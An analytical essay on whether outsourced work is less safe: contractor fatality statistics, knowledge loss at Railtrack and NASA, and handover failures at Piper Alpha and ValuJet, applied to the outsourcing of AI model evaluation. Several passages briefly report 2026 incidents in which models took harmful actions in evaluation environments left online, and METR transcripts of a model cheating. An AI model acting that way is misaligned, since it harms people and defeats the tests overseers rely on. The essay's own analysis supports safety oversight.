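The 2016 ratio of 2.2 is imprecise because one of the two groups had only six deaths. The ratio's logarithm has a standard error of √(1/6 + 1/44), or 0.435. The 95% interval therefore extends by a factor of e^(1.96 × 0.435), or 2.35, on either side of 2.2, from about 0.9 to just over 5. The 2016 data alone are compatible with equal risk for the two groups, and also with contractors facing five times the risk.

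Even that interval is too narrow, because the calculation treats each death as an independent event. Two helicopter crashes caused 19 of the 50 deaths, killing 17 contractors and two company staff. Without the crashes, the contractor rate would have been 1.21 and the company rate 0.60. The ratio would still be about 2, but it would be based on only four company deaths.

IOGP reported 31 deaths in 2018 and 25 in 2019, but two counts of that size can easily differ by six through chance. Commentators often read too much into such changes. JPT's *IOGP Reports Fewer Fatalities and Injuries in 2019* called the fall statistically valid on the grounds that the hours worked were similar. Olav Skar, IOGP's safety director at the time, was more careful in the same article, warning that one major helicopter or process accident could reverse the trend.

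Pooling several years makes the comparison much more reliable. IOGP's rates and hours for 2016 to 2025 imply 46 company deaths in 7.6 billion hours and 271 contractor deaths in 23.5 billion. The pooled FARs are 0.61 and 1.15, a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 2.6. Counting fatal accidents instead of deaths removes most of the distortion from helicopter crashes, since each crash then counts once however many people it killed. There were 39 fatal company accidents and 203 fatal contractor accidents, which lowers the ratio to 1.7, with an interval of 1.2 to 2.4.

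So the gap is probably not due to chance, but pooling does not remove bias. If contractors do more dangerous jobs than employees every year, ten years of data will only give a more precise estimate of the effect of those jobs.

### Miners and petrochemical workers

The best-known figure from mining is that contractors have nearly three times the odds of a fatal accident. It comes from *Factors Associated With Fatal Mining Injuries Among Contractors and Operators* (Muzaffar, Cummings and colleagues, 2013), which analysed 157,410 events that US mine operators and contractors reported to the Mine Safety and Health Administration between 1998 and 2007. Deaths made up 155 of the 14,634 contractor events and 544 of the 142,776 operator events.

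Contractors had 10.7 fatal events for every thousand non-fatal ones and operators' employees had 3.8, which gives an odds ratio of 2.8. This ratio compares how often a reported accident was fatal, not the risk of dying per hour worked. The paper also gives the hours worked, which were 850 million for contractors and 4.82 billion for operators' employees. The FARs are therefore 18.2 and 11.3, and their ratio is 1.6, with an interval of about 1.4 to 1.9.

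The rest of the 2.8 comes from non-fatal accidents, which operators' employees reported at 1.7 times the hourly rate of contractors (1.6 times 1.7 is roughly 2.8). Either contractors really had fewer minor accidents and more deadly ones, or many of their minor accidents were never recorded in the database. Muzaffar and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility.

In another US mining dataset, CDC's *Mining Facts*, contractors had 31.3 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers in 2007 and operators' employees had 19.7, again a ratio of 1.6. In coal mining, however, contractors had the lower rate, at 28.0 against 31.2. Only 18 contractors died in all of US mining that year, so the coal result may be due to chance.

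The main American study of contract labour in chemical plants followed a 1989 explosion that killed 23 people at a Phillips 66 complex in Pasadena, Texas. The federal safety regulator, OSHA, paid the John Gray Institute at Lamar University $1.3 million to find out whether the growing use of contractors had made plants more dangerous. The institute surveyed plant managers across the country, studied nine plants closely, and questioned 300 contracting firms, 600 employees and 600 contract workers.

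Oil & Gas Journal's *Improved Contractor Safety Training Urged* (1991) reports a survey of workers about their own injuries in 1989. Among contract workers, 20% had needed first aid on the job, compared with 16% of employees. The figures were 15% and 9% for injuries that needed a doctor, and 10% and 7% for injuries that led to lost time or light duty. With about 600 people in each group, the difference in doctor-treated injuries is clearly larger than chance would produce, and the difference in lost-time injuries is borderline.

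The results from the nine plants were similar. Oil & Gas Journal's *Contradictions Seen in OSHA's Safety Study* (1990) reported preliminary findings that, where the researchers could get data, contract workers had higher injury and illness rates than permanent employees. The findings did not settle whether the growing use of contractors threatened safety. Oil & Gas Journal's *Petrochem Health, Safety Training at Issue* (1991) reported that the petrochemical industry later disputed the study's criticism of its training.

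### More dangerous jobs

The obvious explanation for the gap is that companies contract out the dangerous work. In the average plant in the John Gray study, contractors worked 50% of the hours in major renovation but only 9% in day-to-day operations. IOGP's figures for 2025 show a similar pattern, with 30 of the 44 contractors who died doing maintenance, drilling or land transport. No contractor or employee died doing office, warehouse or catering work.

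A proper test of the explanation would need death rates for each kind of job, but IOGP does not publish hours for each activity. It does publish hours for broad functions such as drilling, production and construction, which allow a rough test. If employees and contractors had both faced the overall death rate for each function they worked in, employees would have had a FAR of 1.44 in 2025 and contractors 1.32. The actual figures were 0.89 and 1.49, so the gap ran the other way. The expected rate was higher for employees largely because contractors did 92% of the construction hours and construction had a low death rate that year. The same calculation for 2016 also gives employees the higher expected rate.

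That is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, but the functions are very broad. "Production" includes administration, engineering, repairs and maintenance, so a contractor who replaces valves may be in the same category as an employee who plans the work from an office. Contractors in production died at 2.6 times the rate of employees in 2025, and differences between their jobs could explain most of that gap or hardly any of it.

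In mining, differences in where people work may mask part of the contractors' disadvantage. About 42% of the operators' reported events happened underground, compared with 25% of the contractors'. In 2007, the death rate underground was about three times the surface rate, according to CDC. If the shares of events reflect where people spend their hours, comparing workers in the same places would probably show a wider gap than 1.6.

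### Less experience of the site

Contract workers in the John Gray study were younger than employees and newer to the industry. About 45% had worked in it for five years or less, compared with 16% of employees. They had also received less safety training, and their training reduced the chance of injury less than employees' training did.

The mining data record total mining experience separately from experience at a particular mine. Among miners who had accidents, contractors had worked an average of 1.6 years at the mine where the accident happened, and operators' employees 7.5 years. Each extra year at the mine was associated with about 4% lower odds that an accident would be fatal, but more total mining experience was associated with slightly higher odds. Muzaffar and colleagues suspect that the higher odds reflect deaths of experienced miners who were new to the mine, although slower reactions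 with age might also explain them.

These differences did not account for the whole gap. Muzaffar and colleagues adjusted for both kinds of experience, age, and whether the accident happened more than eight hours into the working day. Their model still implies that the odds of a contractor's accident being fatal were about 3 times those of an employee's at surface locations and 1.7 times underground. But the model does not adjust for the person's job or correct for any under-reporting of minor accidents.

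It is unclear whether comparisons of accident rates should adjust for experience. If companies use contractors for short jobs, and people on short jobs never learn the site, then inexperience is one way contracting causes accidents, and adjusting for it would remove part of the effect being measured. Adjusting makes more sense if the contract workers would have been just as new had the company hired them directly, for instance during a hiring boom.

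One plant in the John Gray study suggests that contract work need not mean short tenure. Nearly 90% of its contract employees had worked there since it was built. They earned about as much as the permanent staff, and managers had removed almost all differences in safety practice between the two groups. The main contract employees and the permanent workers there reported the lowest injury and illness rates in the study. However, the plant's own corporation considered it an anomaly. It differed from the other plants in several ways, so the low rates can't be attributed to tenure alone.

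### Missing injuries and uncertain hours

A company is likely to know about a death on its site but may never hear about a contractor's sprained back. In the John Gray survey, 25% of respondents did not know how many contract workers had died at their plants, while 1.4% did not know the number for permanent employees. Respondents who did not know the number of contractor deaths are very unlikely to have had complete records of contractors' minor injuries.

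GAO, the auditing arm of the US Congress, testified that the national injury survey counted contract workers' injuries at petrochemical plants under other industries, such as construction. A plant could therefore lower its industry's recorded injury rate by contracting out dangerous work, without making anyone safer.

US law sets different injury-reporting rules for mine operators and contractors. *Fatal And Nonfatal Injuries* explains that contractors have to report injuries only from certain categories of work, and warns against comparing their figures directly with operators'. *Number and Rate of Mining Nonfatal Lost-time Injuries* shows a lower rate for contractors in every year from 1997 to 2006, ending at 2.0 per 100 full-time workers against 2.8 for operators. Contractors may also have had more reason not to report injuries. In the data Muzaffar and colleagues used, an injured contractor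 had about twice the odds of permanent transfer or dismissal because of the injury.

Comparing injuries of different severity gives a rough check on under-reporting. The table shows the contractors' figure divided by the employees', using rates per hour for the first two datasets and the share of workers injured for the survey.

| Who reported the injuries | Deaths | Less serious injuries |
|---|---|---|
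| Oil and gas companies, to IOGP | 1.9 (2016–2025) | 1.1 for lost-time injuries (2025) |
| Mine operators and contractors, to the US regulator | 1.6 (1998–2007) | 0.6 for all non-fatal accidents (1998–2007) |
| US petrochemical workers, about themselves | No figure | 1.4 for lost time or light duty, 1.7 for doctor-treated injuries (1989) |

In company reports, the gap between contractors' higher injury rates and employees' rates was smaller or absent for less serious injuries, but it remained when researchers asked the workers themselves. Employers leaving out some contractor injuries could explain this difference. However, the industries and years also differ, and contractors may really have fewer but more serious accidents.

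Contractors' hours are uncertain too, because a company knows its own employees' hours from its payroll but usually depends on other firms for its contractors' hours. This uncertainty can change how the two groups compare. *A Deeper Look At Contractor Injuries In Underground Coal Mines* (2011) estimated contractor hours at ten large mines between 1992 and 2007 and compared injury rates mine by mine. At most of these mines, contractors had a significantly higher injury rate than the operator's employees, even though contractors had the lower rate in national figures for mining as a whole for most of that period. In underground coal mining, the industry-wide rates for the two groups had converged since 2005.

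Bad estimates of hours probably can't explain the difference in death rates. If oil companies missed a tenth of their contractors' hours, the true contractor FAR would be 10% lower than the published one. To bring the ratio of contractor to employee FAR down from 1.9 to 1, the companies would have to miss nearly half of contractors' hours every year for a decade.

### Deaths caused by the operator's hazard

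Even a perfectly measured gap between contractors' and employees' accident rates would not show that contractors work less safely. The statistics classify a death by the victim's employer, regardless of who caused the accident.

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 is the clearest example. BP's operators were restarting a processing unit when they overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which ignited. The explosion killed 15 people, all contract workers in or near temporary trailers close to the unit. They were there for maintenance work elsewhere in the refinery and had no part in the restart.

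Accident statistics record the Texas City explosion as 15 contractor deaths and no employee deaths. If BP had put its own office staff in the trailers, the same mistakes would have killed employees instead. Contracting may have played a more limited part, since a company that brings in hundreds of temporary workers has to find space for them. But an AI developer who used these figures to judge how careful the contractors were would be blaming the victims for the operator's errors.

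Responsibility can be more mixed than this when the hazard comes from the client's process and the error is the contractor's. In 2024 two contract maintenance workers died and 13 other people were injured at the PEMEX refinery in Deer Park, Texas. According to Chemical Processing's *Who's Responsible When a Contractor Gets Killed?*, the contractor's crew opened a pipe that still held pressurised hydrogen sulphide, a toxic gas from the refinery's process, instead of an empty section nearby.

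Some deaths in the IOGP data have little to do with the work of either contractors or company employees, but they count towards the FAR in the same way as a fatal fall from a scaffold. The 19 people who died in the 2016 helicopter crashes were travelling together, and who employed them had no bearing on the crashes. Eight of the 27 deaths in 2023 resulted from two assaults or violent acts, and four of the deaths in 2024 were connected with a drone strike in Iraqi Kurdistan.

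### What the rates can say about AI testing

The closest activity to AI evaluation in IOGP's list is "maintenance, inspection, testing", in which 12 contractors and two employees died in 2025. IOGP classifies each death by what the victim was doing at the time, and it leaves out third-party deaths. If an inspector passes a corroded pipe that later bursts, any workers killed are counted under their own activities, and members of the public aren't counted at all. These rates therefore can't show whether contractors judge hazards less well than employees do, which is what a developer would most want to know.

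A more relevant rate for AI would be failures per test run, calculated separately for contracted and in-house tests. Even that could be a misleading measure of how dangerous a set-up is, as the 2026 accidents show. Models took harmful actions in 10 of the 122 runs in AISI's own environment, or 8%, and in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first searched, or 0.004%, all six in Irregular's environment. AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times as high, but it comes from a single exercise in which models were deliberately given internet access, while Anthropic's comes from a huge and varied collection of tests.

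A comparison would also require many more failures. If contracted tests failed twice as often as in-house ones, and developers ran equal numbers of comparable tests of each kind, they would need more than 70 failures in total for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level. The publicly known accidents of 2026 were far fewer, and they were not comparable.

The mining data, though older, suggest that general experience does not make up for being new to a site. An evaluator who has tested dozens of models may likewise miss something peculiar to one developer's systems, though this is an analogy from physical work and nobody has measured it in AI. The difference between contractors and employees also varies from company to company. In 13 of the 54 oil and gas companies that reported both groups for 2023, contractors had a lower injury rate than the company's own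 staff. If AI testing varies as much, a team's record will be a better guide than whether it is in-house.

Developers should also be wary of judging a contractor by its small mistakes. In 2025 the injury rate reported by IOGP fell by about 6% while the death rate rose by 75%, and IMCA's figures also showed injuries falling and deaths rising. Similarly, a testing firm might deliver clean reports and botch very few runs, yet leave its test environment connected to the internet.

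## How outsourcing reduces a company's own knowledge

A developer is more likely to catch a fault like that if its own staff know how the test works. Critics of outsourcing argue that companies gradually lose those staff, and that managers don't notice because the contractor's reports keep arriving. Two well-documented accidents, the Hatfield rail crash and the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, seem to fit this argument, though each fits it only partly. Economists have tried to measure how fast organisations lose knowledge. Their estimates for the same group of shipyards range from losing nearly all of it within a year to losing none.

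### How the loss happens

The loss of knowledge usually starts with a reasonable decision to hire a specialist firm for a job. The company's own staff stop doing that job, and some join the contractor, some retire, and others move to different work. Few newcomers learn the job, because the company no longer does it. The remaining staff read the contractor's results without producing any of their own.

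The contractor also keeps many of the records, including raw data, equipment settings, and notes on its work and failed attempts, and hands over only a report. It keeps them either because the contract doesn't ask for them or because the contractor's methods are what it sells. After a few years the company has many conclusions but little evidence to check them against.

When the contract runs out and the company has to write a new one, its staff may no longer know which parts of the job are difficult, so they specify whatever is easy to count, or they copy the old contract. They also can't easily tell an efficient bid from one that cuts corners. If they choose badly, they learn even less from the next contractor's work and know less still when they write the following contract. This is partly why British nuclear regulators expect site operators to remain "intelligent customers".

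Knowledge can also be lost on the contractor's side. When a contractor's experienced people leave, or the buyer switches firms, the replacements have to relearn the site and its past problems, even if the buyer has kept all its own staff. Remedies for the two kinds of loss can conflict. A buyer that keeps one contractor for twenty years avoids repeated handovers but may become unable to manage without that firm. Keeping a few engineers in-house protects the buyer's judgement, though it doesn't by itself teach a new crew about the plant.

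These losses can also happen when a company does the work in-house. *Organizational Forgetting* (Argote, 2013) lists four ways organisations lose knowledge, all of which can affect an in-house team: people leave, records go missing, technologies become obsolete, and social networks decay. Outsourcing does harm only to the extent that it makes the company forget faster, or learn less, than it would if it did the work itself.

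### What Railtrack knew before Hatfield

On 17 October 2000 a train from London to Leeds was travelling at 185 km/h when a rail broke up beneath it south of Hatfield. The accident killed four people and injured more than 70. The rail was full of cracks from rolling contact fatigue, which develops when heavily loaded wheels repeatedly press and pull on the same strip of steel. Engineers at the technical centre of British Rail, the former state railway, had studied this fatigue in the 1970s.

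The government broke up British Rail in the 1990s. A new private company, Railtrack, took over the track, while other firms bought the 13 businesses that had looked after it. Railtrack then paid contractors to inspect, maintain and renew what it owned. From the start, Railtrack lacked much of the knowledge needed to maintain a railway, rather than losing it gradually, because most of the people who had that knowledge had gone to other companies.

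Kemp's *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash* quotes interviews with two of the Railtrack managers responsible for the part of the network where the crash happened, taken from the Office of Rail Regulation's 2006 final report. The compliance and engineering manager could not follow discussions of track work because they were too technical. The manager in charge of quality standards told investigators, "I do not have knowledge of railway engineering nor railway safety", although the job description had asked for excellent knowledge of both. Two months after the crash, a committee of MPs had already called Railtrack's supervision of safety procedures "totally inadequate", according to Public Finance's *MPs give Railtrack a rough ride* (2000).

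Railtrack was short of records as well as engineers. Morse explains in *The importance of Corporate Memory in accident investigation* that Railtrack planned to replace track and equipment only when their condition required it, instead of at fixed intervals. An owner can do that safely only if it knows the condition of everything it owns, and Morse doubts that Railtrack's database was good enough. In the Health and Safety Commission's *Recommendations by the Hatfield Investigation Board* (2002), the board investigating the crash asked Railtrack to begin installing systems that would show it basic facts, such as the number of track defects, and would keep maintenance information when a contractor changed. This request suggests that Railtrack did not have such systems at the time of the crash in 2000.

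Railtrack was slow to improve its records. According to Hansard (2001), the licence condition requiring it to keep an asset register came into force in April 2001, six months after the crash. By that October, the company had finished assessing the state of its asset information and chosen a strategy for managing it, according to Hansard (2002). The regulator hadn't been able to make up for the missing records in the meantime. The National Audit Office's *Ensuring that Railtrack maintain and renew the railway network* explains that the regulator and Railtrack had never agreed what work Railtrack would do between 1995 and 2001, so there was no baseline for measuring what it had done.

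Although the case so far largely fits what critics of outsourcing would predict, some people at Railtrack's headquarters understood the danger well. In 1999 David Ventry, the company's professional head of track, warned that poor maintenance was a major cause of the rise in broken rails and that failure to meet maintenance standards was widespread. He thought the balance between commercial pressure and safety was "overwhelmingly towards the commercial". The inquiry also saw a letter from December 1999 warning that Railtrack's specification did not guard well enough against this type of fatigue. The rail industry's own inquiry found evidence that Railtrack had known about cracks for two years, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Hatfield report*.

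It's also unclear how much better the old in-house arrangement was at preventing broken rails. An average of about 750 rails broke each year from 1970 to 2010, and British Rail ran the network for most of that time. Morse gives 755 broken rails for 1997/98 and 937 for the following year. The rise was a bad sign, but the contractors had started from a roughly average number.

The investigation board found that the direct cause of the Hatfield crash was a train running at the permitted speed over a rail already identified as being in poor condition. It said Railtrack or its contractors should have replaced the rail or slowed the trains. Railway 200's *Railtrack errors to the Network Rail era* describes how the replacement stalled. One contractor's inspection detected the fault, but a different company won the tender to install the new rail. That company then had to agree dates with Railtrack,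 which paid penalties when it delayed trains. According to RSSB's *Remembering Hatfield*, the replacement was due months after the crash.

Nobody close to the work seems to have both known how urgent the cracks were and had the power to order trains to slow down. One person Morse quotes had never been trained to recognise the cracks or understand their risks. Better knowledge might have led somebody to impose a speed limit, but it might also have made no difference, since Ventry had plenty of knowledge and Railtrack did not act on it properly.

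The final report named two underlying causes. Balfour Beatty Rail Maintenance, the contractor, had failed to manage the inspection and maintenance of the rail effectively, and Railtrack had failed to manage Balfour Beatty's work effectively. Building described the report as a strong attack on the contractor. The investigators recommended more research into how the cracks grow, a review of track and train design, and an end to conflicts between service targets and safety. According to the North Mymms History Project (2023), the report also described a bias towards meeting targets for train delays and a reluctance to impose speed limits. The investigators did not name the decision to outsource as a cause.

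Kemp thinks the inquiry should have gone further, because it said almost nothing about how the railway had reached the point where ordinary running broke its rails. Kemp blames the way the government split up the industry, which left no single person or organisation accountable for overall safety and no shared pool of experts to consult. Before privatisation, any department could ask the technical centre about fatigue or suspension. Kemp declares a conflict of interest as a former engineering director of the business that built the train's locomotive, and blaming governance is convenient for a train builder. But in the same case study Kemp lists stiffer suspensions and more powerful locomotives among the causes, and admits that British Rail had never included this kind of fatigue in its train specifications either. Kemp also points out that airlines, airports and air traffic control are separate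 organisations and still achieve high levels of safety.

Network Rail, which replaced Railtrack, later took maintenance back in-house. Hatfield is strong evidence that a buyer can become unable to supervise the experts it pays. It is weaker evidence that outsourcing destroys knowledge of a danger, because the companies failed to combine knowledge that already existed at headquarters, in the contractor's inspection results and in old research.

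### Columbia

The shuttle *Columbia* broke up during re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and knocked a hole in the left wing, and hot gas entered through it on the way back.

NASA relied on contractors from its early years. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), it had no central safety office in the mid-1960s, and its only safety programme was a "loose federation" that contractors and project offices ran at three centres. This arrangement lasted until January 1967, when a fire killed three Apollo astronauts during a ground test. The useful comparison is between different amounts of contracting and supervision, because there was no earlier period when NASA did everything itself and did it safely.

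NASA was short of money in the 1990s, and in 1996 it put much of the shuttle's routine work under a single contract with United Space Alliance, a joint venture of two aerospace companies. NASA also replaced close inspection of the work with a lighter review that it called "insight", and cut its mandatory inspection points by more than half. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that years of staff cuts and outsourcing had removed much of the experience and hands-on knowledge that NASA needed to oversee safety. This is a fairly clear example of a buyer losing knowledge through outsourcing, although staff cuts alone would have caused some of the loss.

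*Columbia*'s last flight also shows how knowledge can be lost inside a contractor. While the shuttle was in orbit, Boeing engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater. The piece of foam was about 400 times the volume of the debris Crater was meant for. Boeing was moving this work from California to Houston at the time, and the Houston engineer who ran Crater had little experience with it and did not consult the California team that had always done the analysis before. The program predicted serious damage, but the engineers discounted the result, partly because Crater usually overestimated. NASA had not changed contractors, and the experienced people still worked for Boeing.

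Other parts of the story have little to do with contracts. A joint team of NASA and contractor engineers wanted pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, but NASA's own managers did not obtain them. The worried engineers could not say how bad the damage was without the pictures, and the managers wanted proof of a problem before asking for any. More in-house engineers would have helped only if those managers had listened to them.

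The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered the management of the shuttle programme as much a cause of the accident as the foam. It also linked the accident to NASA's budgets, history and culture, and to political compromises. The board's chairman, Hal Gehman, quoted by the aviation journalist Warwick, described the organisational cause as "the loss within NASA of its system of checks and balances". Outsourcing contributed to that loss, but so did money, schedules and the habit of treating earlier foam strikes as harmless. The investigation does not show whether NASA would have saved the crew if it had had the same budget and managers but fewer contractors.

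### How fast organisations forget

Accident investigations can show that somebody lacked knowledge, but seldom how quickly it went. For that, economists have mostly looked at factories, where they can count the output. The most famous data come from the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo ship, during the Second World War. Each yard needed less labour per ship as it gained experience. If a yard never forgot anything, its productivity should depend on all the ships it had ever built, whereas if it did forget, recent ships should count for more than old ones. The usual equation is:

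K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t−1)

K(t) is the organisation's usable knowledge in month t, and q(t−1) is the new experience it gained the month before. λ (lambda) is the share of old knowledge that survives each month. If λ is 1, no knowledge is lost. If work stops, q falls to zero and the share of knowledge left after a year is λ¹².

In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple concluded that the shipyards' knowledge decayed by 15 to 25% a month. After a year, 14% of the knowledge is left at the slower rate and only 3% at the faster one.

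Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to original records in the National Archives and controlled for changes in the mix of ships. The resulting estimates of forgetting were much smaller than earlier ones and "may well be zero". César Hidalgo, who studies how economies accumulate knowledge, puts Thompson's rate at 3 to 6% a month in a passage quoted in kingcnut's *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. Hidalgo adds that a yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year, but this is true only at the upper end of the range. A yard that loses 6% a month keeps 48% of its knowledge after a year, while one that loses 3% keeps 69%.

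Economists have had much the same argument about aircraft. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard found strong support for forgetting in one manufacturer's costs, which did not fall steadily with experience as the simple theory predicts. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* reports that forgetting played a much smaller role when later researchers accounted for shortages of labour and parts in the costs of two airliners, the MD-80 and the L-1011. Waiting for parts raises a factory's costs even when everyone remembers how to build the aircraft, so researchers who leave shortages out of their model will attribute the increase to lost knowledge.

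A second problem is that these studies infer knowledge from productivity. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found that the yards achieved part of their measured gains by building worse ships. Similarly, an AI evaluator who completes more tests each month may have learned the job or may have started skipping checks, and a developer who saw only the number of completed tests could not tell which.

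### An evaluator replaced every six months

Suppose each month of testing adds one unit to an evaluator's knowledge. One developer keeps the same evaluator for two years, and another hires a new one every six months. The table shows how much the current evaluator knows after two years. In the last column, each new evaluator starts with half of what its predecessor knew, because the predecessor kept good records or the two worked together for a time.

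| Share kept each month (λ) | Same evaluator throughout | Fourth evaluator, nothing passed on | Fourth evaluator, half passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 0.95 | 14.2 | 5.3 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 24.0 | 6.0 | 11.3 |

The figures for the case without a handover are the sum of what remains of each month's experience. After n months, that sum is (1 − λⁿ)/(1 − λ) when λ is below 1.

You might expect fast forgetting to be the strongest argument against changing evaluators, but it's the weakest.

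At λ = 0.75, an evaluator with two years' service has forgotten almost everything from before the last few months, so a newcomer reaches 82% of that evaluator's level within six months. The newcomer reaches only 37% at λ = 0.95, and 25% with no forgetting. Long service is worth most when people and organisations remember well, so the shipyards' 3% figure is the wrong number to use to argue for keeping evaluators longer.

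The 3% figure matters more for the developer's own staff. If they stop testing altogether, they keep 3% of their knowledge after a year at the fast rate of forgetting and 54% at the slow rate. If their knowledge was stable and they now do only a quarter of the tests, it eventually settles at a quarter of its old level at either rate. This takes about a year at the fast rate, but at the slow rate they still have 47% after two years. That decline is gradual enough that managers could believe outsourcing has done no harm.

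These results depend heavily on how much knowledge each evaluator passes to the next. If forgetting is slow, passing on half of it raises the fourth evaluator's knowledge from 5.3 to 8.2 units. The calculation also assumes that new evaluators know nothing beyond what they are given. A firm that has tested other developers' models will already know a lot about testing, though the mining data suggest that general experience may not make up for being new to a site.

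The model also treats all knowledge as interchangeable, but averages are a poor guide to losing something only one person knows. Losing 5% of a shipyard's speed is a nuisance. If only one engineer remembers that a test machine has a second network connection, the company loses that knowledge entirely when the engineer leaves.

λ combines forgetting with obsolescence. Liberty ships changed little between 1942 and 1944, but AI tests can become too easy within months, as METR's hardest software tasks did with Claude Mythos 5. Evaluators may remember an old test perfectly and still have little use for it. A handover can't keep knowledge from becoming obsolete, and the faster that happens, the less a developer loses by changing evaluators.

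### What an AI developer would lose

Evaluators learn a lot that never gets into a report. They may build several versions of a test before one works, discarding some because the model could guess the answer or a tool kept crashing. A successor who doesn't know this may waste a week rebuilding a discarded version, or use one without noticing the flaw.

Knowledge of near misses is even easier to lose. Suppose an engineer notices just before a run that the evaluation environment can reach the internet, closes the connection and starts the run. Nothing has gone wrong, so the engineer has no incident to report. But the next team would want to know that the standard set-up can leave a connection open, especially after the events of 2026.

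A company can also lose the reasons behind its thresholds. An evaluator might treat a 20% success rate on some task as grounds for concern. It may have chosen 20% because skilled humans succeed that often, or because it needed a number before a deadline. A later team that has only the number can't tell whether to change it when models or tasks change. This can happen without a contractor too. In a test it ran itself, AISI stuck for too long with an old decision to allow open internet access.

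AI developers have one large advantage over railways, because computers can record nearly everything a model does in a test. Anthropic could search months-old transcripts and rerun parts of an incident with the evidence changed, whereas railway engineers can't repeat last year's inspection on the rail as it was then. To re-examine an old test this way, a developer has to keep the transcripts and the exact version of the model, and have enough of the test environment to make sense of both.

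Transcripts still leave out most of what the people involved were thinking. They can show that a model reached the internet, but not what Anthropic and Irregular had each assumed about the connection or why nobody had configured the isolation controls. A later team could use METR's transcripts of GPT-5.6 Sol to recount the instances of cheating, but it could not compare the results with earlier tests without knowing how METR had decided what counted as cheating in them.

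Somebody also has to know what to look for, as Anthropic's incomplete first search showed. AI can do much of the reading and may well make old records far more useful than they were to Railtrack or NASA, but it can't recover a reason that nobody wrote down.

There is no direct evidence yet that outsourcing has reduced what any AI developer knows. A good study would follow a developer's staff before and after the work moved out. It could ask them to reproduce an old result or find a fault planted in a contractor's test, but nobody has published anything like this. The Irregular incidents are the closest evidence, but they show only that the customers did not know their tests were online, not that those companies had once understood such tests better.

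Developers still have internal evaluation teams, so a company's own testing has probably stopped completely in a few specialities at most. Advanced cyber testing, which several developers have bought from Irregular, is a plausible candidate. Those developers could fairly easily find out whether their own staff could now design such a test, or spot a bad one, by asking them to try.

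## Information lost between company and contractor

A company that keeps plenty of expert staff can still make a fatal decision when only someone at another firm knows a fact they need. Such facts often go unshared unintentionally. Each side may assume that the other checks the finished job, so neither raises the subject. Or someone may forget to mention the fact at a shift handover, or write it on a form that only one side reads.

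These gaps would matter much less if, before the work went ahead, somebody compared what both sides knew. But companies that divide up a job often divide up the checking too, leaving nobody to check how the parts fit together. Investigators of the Piper Alpha fire, the ValuJet crash in the Everglades and the Deepwater Horizon blowout traced where information was lost between the companies involved.

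### Piper Alpha

Occidental's oil and gas platform Piper Alpha exploded and burned in the North Sea on the night of 6 July 1988. The accident killed 167 men, according to Macleod and Richardson's *Piper Alpha* (2018). There were 189 contract workers and 37 of the operator's own staff on the platform, according to *Caledonia North Sea Ltd v London Bridge Engineering Ltd* (2002), a House of Lords judgment on who should bear the cost of compensation. The disaster led to claims against 24 contractors.

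The platform had two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid that comes up with natural gas. Normally one pump ran while the other stood by. Each had a relief valve to protect it from excess pressure. That day pump A was out of service for maintenance. A contractor, Score, had removed its relief valve for testing and covered the open pipe with a blind flange, a metal disc that bolts over the end. The job wasn't finished when the day shift ended at 18:00. No crane was available to lift the valve back into place, according to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*. AIChE's *Piper Alpha case history* adds that finishing that evening would have meant overtime, so the work stopped until the next day.

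The people on the valve job knew that pump A had no relief valve, and their permit to work made clear that nobody was to start the pump. The supervisor took the permit to the control room, found the process staff busy talking, wrote "SUSP" (suspended) on it, and left it on the desk.

The night shift needed that information at about 21:45, when pump B stopped and would not restart. The day shift had told them about the maintenance on pump A, but nobody had mentioned the valve at the handover, and neither the control-room log nor the maintenance log referred to it (CCPS, *Remembering Piper Alpha*, 2013). The pump overhaul had a separate permit and, according to Loss Prevention Bulletin (2018), had not yet started. As far as the night shift could tell, pump A was still intact, so it was sensible to start it. When they did, condensate escaped through the flange and ignited.

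The permit system should have passed this information to the night shift. A platform issues permits from one central point so that jobs don't conflict, according to Oil & Gas Journal's (1990) coverage of Lord Cullen's public inquiry. This pump had two permits, and nobody on the night shift read them together. Looking at the pump probably wouldn't have helped because, according to SPE's *Process Safety*, the relief valves were in a different part of the platform.

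Cullen criticised Occidental for inadequate training in the permit system and for taking the absence of reported problems as a sign that all was well. Managers also hear of no problems when people leave permits on a desk without consequence.

Even in a perfect handover, the contractor could have told the night shift only that the valve was missing, not that the flange would leak. Macleod and Richardson note that nobody had tested the flange for leaks. A court later found that a Score employee had not fitted it securely and that one of the operator's employees had let condensate into the pipe, according to *Caledonia North Sea Limited against British Telecommunications Plc and linked appeals*, a summary by the law firm CMS.

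### ValuJet Flight 592

ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire after leaving Miami on 11 May 1996 and crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people aboard. The fire started among boxes of chemical oxygen generators in the forward cargo hold. The generators supply oxygen to passengers' emergency masks through a reaction that also gives off intense heat. SabreTech, ValuJet's maintenance contractor, had removed them from three other ValuJet aircraft because they had reached the end of their 12-year shelf life (Flight Safety Foundation, 1996).

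A generator can expire unused, and many of these could still fire. SabreTech's mechanics could have known this, because their job included fitting safety caps to unused generators. They did not fit the caps, and somebody signed the work cards anyway, according to BTW Media. A stock clerk who did not understand the hazard then labelled the generators "empty", according to AVweb's *Close-Up*.

ValuJet's staff at the airport needed to know that the oxygen generators were live. The ramp agent and the first officer estimated the weight of the shipment, and the boxes went into the forward hold with three tyres. The crew had no way to fight a fire there. The aviation journalist Lopez reported that the only protection was that a fire would run short of air. That is of little use against cargo that makes its own oxygen.

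Reading the permit on Piper Alpha would have prevented the accident, because the permit was accurate. ValuJet's paperwork was wrong, so reading it carefully would only have made the first officer more confident. To find the error, someone who knew what an unused oxygen generator looked like had to open a box and check.

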